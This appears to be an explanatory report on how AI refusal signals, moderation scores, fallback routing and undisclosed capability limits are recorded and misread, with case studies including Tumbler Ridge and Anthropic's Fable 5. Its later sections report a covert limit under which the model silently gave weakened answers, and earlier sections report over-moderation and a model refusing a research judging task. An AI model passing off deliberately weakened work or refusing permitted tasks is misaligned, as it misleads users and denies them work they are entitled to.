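The most serious problem for deployers is that a model can refuse without producing a refusal code. According to Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals, a classifier block produces the stop_reason "refusal", a request that fails validation produces a 400 error, and a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as a "standard text response". The deployer's program receives "I'd rather not help with that" in the same form as an ordinary answer. Anthropic documented this distinction in September 2025, but deployers can easily overlook it because they would expect a code named "refusal" to cover all refusals.

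A deployer who counts only filter stops can miss most refusals. In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, models wrote 2,461 refusals and providers' filters stopped 58 requests, so filter stops made up about 2% of the total. That figure isn't an estimate for any real product, because the prompts were designed to be harmful and the share would be higher for a model with strict classifiers, such as Fable 5.

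Counting codes can also get the direction of a change wrong. Take a deployer with 100,000 requests a month (again, the numbers are invented).

| | Trained refusals | Classifier blocks | Rate on the deployer's dashboard | True refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 1,200 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| After an update | 400 | 600 | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The developer has made the model refuse less often and the classifier stricter. The dashboard shows refusals doubling, although users are getting a third fewer refusals. To detect that drop, the deployer would have to examine the replies, for example by having a second model label them, and accept some labeling errors.

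Some of Anthropic's other labels make refusals harder to recognize. In a batch, where a deployer submits many requests together, a refused request gets the result type "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for longer tasks, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which usually marks an ordinary finish. Anthropic therefore tells deployers to check a second field as well, but that field can be null even when the turn was refused.

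In two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, deployers make opposite mistakes about the same field. These examples don't show how common either mistake is.

In the thread *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a deployer reported as a bug that the refusal field was null even when the model's reply was an apology for not helping. Another participant explained that OpenAI fills the field when the model can't write the apology in its ordinary reply, as with structured outputs. The deployer's expectation was still reasonable. The thread quotes OpenAI's description of the field as a way to detect whether the model has refused "instead of output matching the schema", and a participant argued that this implied the field would work for all calls.

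The tests in that thread suggest that the refusal field was unreliable even with a fixed format. When the format had room for text, GPT-4o mini put "I'm sorry" there and left the refusal field null. When the format allowed only a whole number, the model returned a word count of zero, again with no refusal marked. A deployer storing that result would have recorded a measurement of zero when there was no answer. A participant eventually got GPT-4o to fill the field by asking, under a strict schema, how to kill someone, but the original poster still didn't trust the feature.

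In the other thread, *New "Refusal" response in prompt*, a deployer whose software had reviewed documents through the API for more than a year reported that "refusal" and "null" had started to appear in responses. The deployer suspected that OpenAI had made a safety feature stricter, but the model had not refused anything. A participant who had the same problem after switching to GPT-4o mini found that OpenAI had added a line to its responses. The participant's software, which extracted the reply from the surrounding code, was now including that line. The solution was to end the extraction at the end of the content field.

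The first deployer mistook "refusal: null" for a fault, and the second mistook it for a refusal. The null value means only that OpenAI has put no refusal in that field, so the model may have answered the question, written an apology as ordinary text or returned a meaningless zero.

### From the API to the user's screen

Anthropic advises deployers to write their own user-friendly refusal messages. In May 2026, it told them in the Chinese edition of its streaming guide that they had to, because it supplied none. The example response in that edition had a stop_reason but no category or explanation. A deployer who built an app then and hasn't revised it may still be showing users the same message for every category of refusal.

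The caveats tend to disappear at this stage because developers put them in the wording of messages, and both Anthropic and OpenAI tell deployers to rely on codes instead. This is sound engineering advice, but in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a forum thread about GPT-5, the error message describes the prompt as "potentially violating our usage policy", while the code is simply "invalid_prompt". A program that relies on the code may therefore drop the word "potentially".

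A compatibility layer, software that lets a program written for one developer's interface use another developer's models, can remove the refusal signal. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, from 2025, lists the refusal field as "Always empty" in its response table, and the Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, still did in June 2026. If a deployer's program checks OpenAI's refusal field and the deployer switches to Claude through this layer, the check will never find a refusal. The layer still passes on finish_reason, so a program that checks it may still detect that something stopped the reply.

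The layer also ignores refusal fields in earlier messages and drops most unsupported fields without an error, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. If an OpenAI model declined a question and the deployer then sends the conversation to Claude, the refusal won't reach Claude. Anthropic intends the layer mainly for testing and comparing models, but it could distort comparisons of how often they refuse.

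In *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, a deployer reported that Google's Gemini rejected any conversation history containing "refusal: null", which OpenAI's Java software adds automatically to record that there was no refusal. The model answered the first message normally, but the second request failed with a 400 error. Google's Interactions API also uses HTTP 400 for safety blocks, so a program that checks only the status could mistake this formatting fault for a refusal. A reply in the thread said that the relevant team had received the feedback.

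Sometimes deployers can't tell whose system blocked a request. In *OpenAI Apps Call Tool*, a deployer's tool occasionally failed with "403: Invocation is blocked on safety". The message didn't include OpenAI's name or the reason for the block. The deployer searched its own network software for the error, found nothing and asked whether OpenAI had sent it. Another participant had found that a price written as "€170.00" triggered the block but simple test values didn't. The participants traced the block to an OpenAI policy by trial and error.

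A block can also produce no message. When a user may be breaking OpenAI's rules, the company may hold back the reply while it runs further checks. If the checks fail, the reply never starts. OpenAI suggests that deployers show a loading spinner during the delay, and the student would see the same spinner if her internet connection were slow.

OpenAI is more careful with its own users. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. The article suggests that users try a narrower version of their request, then tells them that rewording a request doesn't change whether it is allowed. In June 2026, OpenAI added that a run of risky-looking requests could lead to temporary checks on everything an account sent, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. A student who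 saw such a notice on her history essay would need to know about these temporary checks to interpret it correctly, and a deployer's app may have no page that explains them.

### The same model through an API and an app

A deployer might try to find out what a model refuses by typing questions into the developer's own app. This works only if the app and the API behave alike. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website, during one week in October 2025. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive subjects, with 20 on each. A fixed instruction preceded every prompt. The team entered the website prompts by hand because the sites blocked automated entry.

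Two of the researchers, working together, then compared each pair of replies and decided which was more moderated, meaning more restricted or hedged. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, each did the same separately. The team had also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt, with safety as the stated reason.

| Model | Judge | Website more moderated | API more moderated |
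|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Humans | 6% | 4% |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 18% | 9% |
| Gemini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | Humans | 3% | 1% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 18% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. Every row leans that way, but only Claude's judgments show a difference too large to attribute to chance, and on ChatGPT's replies Claude agreed with the human judges in only 14% of cases. With 100 statements per model, the human judges found only ten differences between website and API for Gemini and four for ChatGPT. If website and API were equally strict, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Gemini's 6 to 4 about three times in four, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about 12% of the time.

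A fourth judge, a text classifier the team had trained for earlier work, labelled each reply separately. Overall, it marked 82% of website replies and 58% of API replies as moderated. But for Gemini the result was reversed, with 78% for the website and 89% for the API, so the overall gap came entirely from ChatGPT.

The replies clearly differed in length. Gemini's were 34% longer through the API, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer on the website. The researchers couldn't determine why the interfaces differed. Longer replies have more room for the cautions that some judges counted as moderation. Without harmless questions for comparison, it is also hard to tell a stricter policy from a different writing style.

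Two other studies, on different behaviours, found gaps between the API and the consumer website or app, in both directions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. A version of xAI's Grok scored about the same through both interfaces in November 2025, but its website score later fell almost to zero while its API score stayed at 75. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the website (35.7) than through the API (15.0). *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. ChatGPT-5 showed smaller differences, and its behaviour was somewhat worse in the app.

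A deployer therefore has good reason to test the exact interface its product will use rather than assume that the app is stricter. Similarly, if ChatGPT answers the student's question about worms after the study app has refused it, she may conclude that the deployer added its own rule. But both products could be running the same model, and the deployer may have added nothing.

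## What safety flags and risk scores mean

A risk score is a number that a screening program gives to a text. If the score is high enough, the program flags the text. Many of the stops that refusal codes record begin with such a score, and deployers can also use screening programs on their own posts and chats. Two people who see the same flag may disagree about how likely the harm was or how bad it would have been.

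### From a score to a flag

The program scores the text for each category of harm, such as harassment or hate speech. It compares each score with a threshold that somebody has chosen and flags the text if a score exceeds it. Then a person or another program acts on the flag, perhaps by hiding the text or sending it to a reviewer.

A score may stand for the probability that a text is harmful or for the severity of the harm, and the two can rank the same messages in opposite orders. Suppose a school's chat service scores two messages. The first, "You're an idiot", is almost certainly an insult, but a mild one. The second, "On Friday I finish off the whole class", probably comes from a teacher with marking to finish, but it would be very serious if it were a threat.

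| | Probability | Severity | Flag if probability exceeds 0.5 | Flag if severity exceeds 0.5 | Flag if either does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text B | 0.3 | 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |

A threshold on probability flags only the insult, while the same threshold on severity flags only the remark about Friday. The school's staff see the word "flagged" in both cases. If they assume the flag tracks probability when it tracks severity, they will conclude that a tired teacher is likely to kill someone.

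Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.18 for A and 0.27 for B, which correctly puts B first. But the product is only meaningful if a severity of 0.9 is four and a half times as bad as a severity of 0.2, and a massacre is much more than four and a half times as bad as an insult.

### What Google and OpenAI report

On Vertex AI, Google's filter can report a probability score and a severity score for each Gemini reply, both between 0 and 1, in each of four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google converts every score into one of four levels, from negligible to high. By default, an active filter blocks a reply when either score reaches the level the deployer chose. Google calls this method "SEVERITY", although it uses both scores.

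The filter that deployers set in Google's web console uses only probability. If the console and API filters both block only the highest level, the API will stop a reply that scores like text B, but the console's filter will let it through. Probability and severity levels with the same name can also correspond to different scores. In one of Google's sample outputs, a harassment probability of 0.72 and a harassment severity of 0.31 both count as "medium".

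Google returns no scores when its filters are off, as they are by default on recent models, so a missing score doesn't mean that a reply was harmless. Another setting returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a separate service that scores the text a deployer sends it. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) describes the endpoint as it worked in 2025, when it returned a confidence value between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no verdict for each category. The confidence value is closer to a measure of how likely the text is to belong in a category than of how severe it is. A deployer who sorted messages by this value to find the most dangerous would probably rank a clear insult above an ambiguous threat of a massacre.

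Even a confidence value isn't necessarily a probability. If scores are calibrated, about 90% of texts that score 0.9 are harmful, but Fasching and Lelkes caution that confidence values don't measure accuracy. To learn how often a score of 0.9 is right, a deployer needs people to label a sample of its own texts.

### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged text. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a real threat, *M* the cost of missing a real threat and *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm. On average, acting costs less than not acting when

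*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that missing a threat does 100 units of harm (all the harm figures are invented). If acting means that a reviewer spends five minutes on the message, a false alarm might do 1 unit of harm, and the threshold for acting is about 1%. If acting means sending police to a teenager's home, a false alarm might do 25 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 20%. A message with a 10% chance of being a real threat should therefore go to the reviewer but not to the police.

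Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a shooting that the system missed, so the formula can't be used to calculate a threshold. But it does explain why one company can sensibly apply several thresholds to the same score, and why outsiders learn little from hearing that "the system flagged it" unless they know what action the threshold was for.

When a classifier becomes more accurate, its flags are more likely to be correct, even if the action they trigger stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a classifier that scores images to help reviewers find child sexual abuse material. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. If an older tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 300 were abusive (invented numbers),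 the new one would flag 520, also including 300 abusive ones. The share of correct flags would rise from 30% to 58%, so reviewers who had learned to assume a flag was a false alarm would now usually be wrong.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes tested whether seven systems give the same text the same score. The systems were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They asked the general models for a number and a yes-or-no verdict, without defining hate speech.

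The researchers built about 1.3 million English sentences from a template. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of 55 hateful phrases. Most also ended with an incitement, ranging from a mild suggestion of exclusion to a specific call to action. The groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, and some of the names were slurs. To test for false positives, the researchers used nearly 380,000 further sentences that were positive or neutral.

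On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave them 0.51. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large for this scale. Scores were highest and most consistent for hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender. They were lower and less consistent for groups defined by education, class or a special interest such as animal rights.

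| System | Average for hate against "woke people" | Average for hate against "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The score from OpenAI's endpoint nearly doubled when the target changed from "woke people" to Christians, while the score from Mistral's hardly changed. OpenAI may have intended a difference like this, since many platforms' rules protect religion but not political outlook. A deployer who expected the score to measure how nasty a sentence is would still misread it.

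Neither company had clearly documented its threshold, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred both from the verdicts. OpenAI's endpoint appeared to flag sentences that scored about 0.40 or higher, and Mistral's those that scored 0.629 or higher. A sentence that scored 0.5 on both would be flagged by OpenAI but not by Mistral. Mistral's higher threshold did not make its endpoint more lenient, because it gave hateful sentences such high scores. A deployer that switches from one endpoint to the other but keeps its own cut-off of, say, 0.7 unintentionally changes its policy.

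The general models had no single score threshold for answering "yes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "yes" to nearly every hateful sentence containing certain slurs, whatever score they gave it, but for other groups they did so only at higher scores.

The systems also differed in what they scored as hate speech. For positive sentences containing anti-Black slurs, of the form "All [slur] are great people", Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes conclude that some systems treat a slur or a group's name as decisive, while others give more weight to the sentiment of the whole sentence. People also disagree about which approach is right, and the label on a flag doesn't show which one the system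 used.

The template can vary only the group's name, so nothing else in the sentence can explain a different score. But people rarely write this way. They use coded language, sarcasm and references to earlier messages, so the study can't show how often these systems disagree about real posts. It also can't show which system is right, because it has no human judgements to compare them with. The researchers are now making that comparison, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

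The averages probably overstate some of the disagreement, because an endpoint's confidence, Perspective's toxicity score and a number that a chat model writes on request are different quantities and aren't directly comparable. Differences within one system, such as the one between OpenAI's scores for Christians and for "woke people", don't have this problem. Fasching and Lelkes's sentences ranged from insults to explicit calls for harm, so the wide spread of scores from OpenAI's endpoint isn't necessarily the inconsistency they take it to be. A system that scored all the sentences alike, as Mistral's nearly did, would be less useful for telling insults from calls for harm.

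Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs, so its average leaves out some of the worst material. A deployer who used it as a moderator would have had to decide what a refusal meant. All these models are now old, and the exact figures shouldn't be applied to their successors.

### Language and location

The same query can also get different treatment depending on the user's location and language. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study presented in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models through connections in 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 replies. They measured how chat models answer, not how moderation systems score text, but users experience the two in much the same way.

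They distinguish hard moderation, an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which includes partial answers, changes of subject, lectures on ethics, referrals to helplines and even false information. Soft moderation appeared in 14.3% of replies in German and 24.9% in Zulu. Location made a difference even with one model and one set of statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements at a rate 74% higher for connections from India than for connections from Brazil. (If the Brazilian rate were 10%, an invented figure, the Indian rate would be 17.4%.)

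The choice of model sometimes mattered far more. The online version of DeepSeek moderated the Chinese statements about religion almost 20 times as often as ChatGPT-4o-mini did.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the gap between German and Zulu comes from incomplete training data or, more worryingly, from deliberate bias. Incomplete data seems more likely. A model that is poor at Zulu may give vague or wrong answers unintentionally, and the definition of soft moderation is broad enough to count some of those. The team checked its classifier by hand and found it more than 95% accurate, but that check only tests whether the classifier correctly identifies evasive or false replies, not why the model gave them. A Zulu speaker who gets a vague answer is even less able to tell whether the model is being cautious or is just poor at Zulu.

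### What happens after a flag

A flag's meaning also depends on how far the company has escalated it. The company may only log the flag, or it may block the text, review the account, ban the user or call the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that can follow a ChatGPT conversation about violence.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What OpenAI has concluded by then |
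|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers, blocklists and other software | The activity may break the rules |
| Dismissal | A trained reviewer who reads the context | The risk is low, or there was no violation |
| Ban | OpenAI's staff, with a right of appeal | The user broke the rules badly enough to lose access |
| In-depth investigation | Staff who apply structured criteria | The case shows signs of serious real-world harm |
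| Police referral | Staff, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in hard cases | The risk to others is imminent and credible |

People call a conversation "flagged" at every stage. A newspaper can truthfully report that OpenAI flagged a user whether a reviewer dismissed the chat after a minute or OpenAI reported the user to the police.

What happens after a flag depends on the type of harm. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they know about. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases. For threats of violence, the company largely decides for itself whether to make a report. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

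OpenAI can also show the user the consequence. Since November 2026, someone who asks ChatGPT for child abuse material gets a 24-hour suspension and an on-screen warning that points to specialist support. The suspension makes the warning hard to mistake for a technical fault.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. On 10 February 2026, according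 to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and one other person at the local school, and then herself.

OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. On 26 February its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Inside OpenAI, the flag meant that the user had broken the rules and should lose her account. After the killings, people outside the company saw the same flag as a warning that OpenAI had not shared. Solomon said that "of course a failure" had occurred, as Taylor (2026) reported in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*.

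Some of this is hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 5,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of them belong to future attackers. Reporting every banned account would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. But a dozen employees don't usually debate a routine ban, so some of them must have thought at the time that this case might be one that should go to the police.

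In lawsuits described in Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the police, but the company's global affairs team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Chris Lehane, the head of that team, was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. If the investigators did recommend a referral, OpenAI's own specialists had read the flag as a warning eight months before the shooting, which greatly weakens the defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight. British Columbia has also sued, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

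OpenAI did change its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. The letter describes the changes as the work of "several months", so some of them probably predate the shooting. Under the new protocol, O’Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. The company also promised:

- a direct point of contact with the Canadian police
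- better detection of banned users who come back, since the teenager had opened a second account that OpenAI found only after her name became public
- periodic reviews of the thresholds that its automated systems use to detect violence

A new threshold doesn't by itself reopen old cases. A conversation that reviewers decided in 2025 warranted only a ban might have warranted a police referral a few months later. Solomon therefore asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. He later said the company would do so, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

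In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*). The company's public wording had also become firmer. It had once written that it "may refer" a case of imminent danger to law enforcement, but by the end of April it was writing "we notify law enforcement".

Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that even the softer wording angered users when OpenAI first published it. They objected to the company reading their chats and passing some to the police, which is roughly what the ministers later blamed it for not doing. OpenAI can't satisfy both groups by adjusting the threshold, because lowering it exposes more people who were writing a thriller or venting about a boss, while raising it misses more people who meant what they wrote.

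Outsiders can't tell where the threshold for referral lies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI published the figure of over 200 referrals on 30 October 2026 without a breakdown or a number for any earlier quarter. That figure would suggest a low threshold if reviewers had looked at 400 serious cases, but a high one if they had looked at 40,000 (both case counts are invented). Other developers may be no clearer. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a post on a consultant's own website, claims that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

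OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples. The examples may be more useful than the data to someone wondering how ChatGPT will treat her crime novel, particularly if they include cases that OpenAI's reviewers decided not to report.

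## Fallback models, ended conversations and limits the user is not told about

Instead of refusing a flagged request, a company can pass it to a weaker model, end the conversation, or let the model answer while secretly limiting its abilities. A reply given under a secret limit looks like any other, so the user has to judge whether the lack of a notice means there was no limit.

### How a fallback works

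When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a second, weaker Claude model can answer it instead. Anthropic's own apps do this by default, showing a notice and labeling the reply. According to Anthropic, the app then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the request or send it to the weaker model.

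Through the API, a second model answers only if the deployer has asked for one. Deployers can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a "fallback" block, which records the model that declined, the model that took over and the category. Anthropic therefore describes fallbacks as visible, but they are visible to the deployer's program and not necessarily to the user.

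If the second model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the original refusal. A student could therefore be refused when the system is busy and get an answer to the same question later, under the same rules.

A single reply can also come from two models. If an app displays words as they arrive and the classifier interrupts partway through, the second model continues from the text already written. By then the API has identified Fable 5 as the model, so a program that labels replies using that first identification will attribute the whole reply to Fable 5. The marker appears where the second model takes over, but programs have to check for it.

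Users can't reliably tell from the quality of an answer that another model has taken over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety and test report on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, gives results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. Safeguards stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with this help, Mythos 5 scored 88%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% alone. On most such tasks, a programmer would get a correct program from any of the three and would need a label to know which one wrote it.

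### Later turns without a marker

For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the model that took over. This is called sticky routing, and it saves the deployer from paying for attempts that would probably fail again. Because no model has declined these later requests, the responses carry no fallback marker.

Suppose a deployer runs a coding assistant on Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. (The conversation is invented.)

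| The user's message | What happens | Who answers | Marker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why does my port scanner crash?" | Fable 5's classifier stops the request | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Ten minutes later: "Write a birthday message for my sister" | The API goes straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Two hours later: "Suggest a cake recipe" | The API tries Fable 5 again, and the classifier reacts to the port scanner question, which is still in the conversation | Opus 4.8 | Yes |

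The marker records a handover, not who wrote the reply. A reader who takes it as a record of authorship could conclude that Fable 5 wrote the birthday message and that something about the cake was suspicious.

The error can be large. If a hypothetical 20-turn conversation falls back on the third turn and stays on the fallback model, Opus 4.8 writes 18 replies but the deployer's log shows one marker. Deployers can avoid this error by checking the usage record that Anthropic includes in each response, which lists every model that ran. On a sticky turn, the record has an entry for the fallback model and none for the requested model. The fallback entry also appears when that model ran and refused, so the program has to check the stop reason as well.

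### The two kinds of limit on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with special limits in four areas, but told the general public about only three. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. Anthropic said it would send requests in these areas to Opus 4.8 and promised to inform users whenever it did. It also said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. A reader would naturally conclude that they were using the full model unless they were told otherwise.

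The fourth limit concerned help with building frontier AI models, for instance with the systems that train them or the design of specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card, which runs to 319 pages. The programmer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable 5 would answer, less well than it could. Anthropic listed three ways of arranging this:

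- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- steering vectors, which are adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of the model or a small addition to it

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi quotes a promise from the same passage that Claude "will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with the limit's purpose. The limit also fits poorly with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which Claude should not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. Because the company imposed the limit from outside the model, Claude might have been entirely sincere, but the user would still have received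 a weakened answer without being told.

Critics found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they thought a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them it won't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to tools he needed "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

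Other critics would have objected even if Anthropic had disclosed the limit. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limit would hurt people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had aimed the limit at the infrastructure for the largest models, so most medical researchers would probably never have encountered it, though none of them could have checked whether they had.

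Within 48 hours, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. Willison records that it promised users they would see this "every time it happens" and promised deployers a reason in the API response. The change made the restriction visible but did not remove it. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category, while *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's reasons for keeping competitors away from the model and treats only the hiding as a serious mistake.

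Users had little time to see the new notice before Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June.

### A confusion that the revised system card makes worse

Some press accounts merged the two kinds of limit. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers noticed that Fable 5 would "quietly reroute requests to a lesser model". The original system card ruled out rerouting for the hidden limit, and Anthropic announced the rerouting that did happen, in cybersecurity and biology. The critics Goldman quotes were also reacting to a paragraph they had read, and her account doesn't describe anyone detecting the hidden limit while using Fable 5.

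If a system secretly reroutes a request, a log may name the other model that wrote the answer. The model's name would not have revealed a hidden limit of the kind Anthropic described, because a label reading "Fable 5" would have been true.

A reader who checks the system card today will probably conclude that Engadget was right. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, and the section on safeguards now describes a fallback to an Opus model for all four areas. The change log at the front does record that an earlier version described different safeguards, and a later section on the model's welfare adds that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The original wording survives in passages that Willison and others copied at the time.

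### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic defended its first choice by saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

A reasonable argument for hiding a limit is that the developer can block fewer harmless requests. If a notice appears whenever the limit applies, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To stop him, the developer has to block everything close to the dangerous requests too, which catches more harmless ones. If the limit is hidden, the attacker gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is a good one, which might mean running an expensive experiment if he asked for advice on training a large model. The developer then doesn't have to block the nearby requests, and honest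 engineers who make them get the full model instead of a notice and a weaker one.

But the attackers here would be rival AI developers, who are unusually well equipped to test an answer because they can put the same question to several models and compare. Hiding the limit would slow them down for a while, but would work much better against a small team that lacks the money to check.

The claim of "very few false positives" is also hard to verify when the limit is hidden. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it has wrongly blocked, and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards. Users who don't know that a limit has affected them can't report it, so a hidden safeguard may look more precise than it is.

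Later events give some evidence on whether secrecy was necessary. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. By September, though, frontier AI development was one of the three billed categories, which are those with low volumes of false positives. A low volume may only mean that few people ask such questions. Still, Anthropic took about three months to produce a visible safeguard that it considers reasonably precise, so the hidden one would have saved at most that much time.

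### What the absence of a notice means

The lack of a notice tells a user that nothing was held back only if the developer always sends one when something is. Let *h* be the share of her requests that the system limits and *n* the chance that a limited request produces a notice. If unlimited requests never produce one, the chance that the system has limited a request that came back without a notice is

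*h*(1 − *n*) / (1 − *hn*)

This chance is zero if *n* is 1, however common the limits are, and equals *h* if *n* is 0, in which case she learns nothing from the missing notice. With an invented *h* of 5%, the chance is about 0.5% if the developer sends notices 90% of the time, which most people could accept.

For requests about frontier AI development, *n* was zero at launch. Anthropic put the affected share of traffic at 0.03% and expected the effect to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the problem was negligible for nearly everyone. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected 3%.

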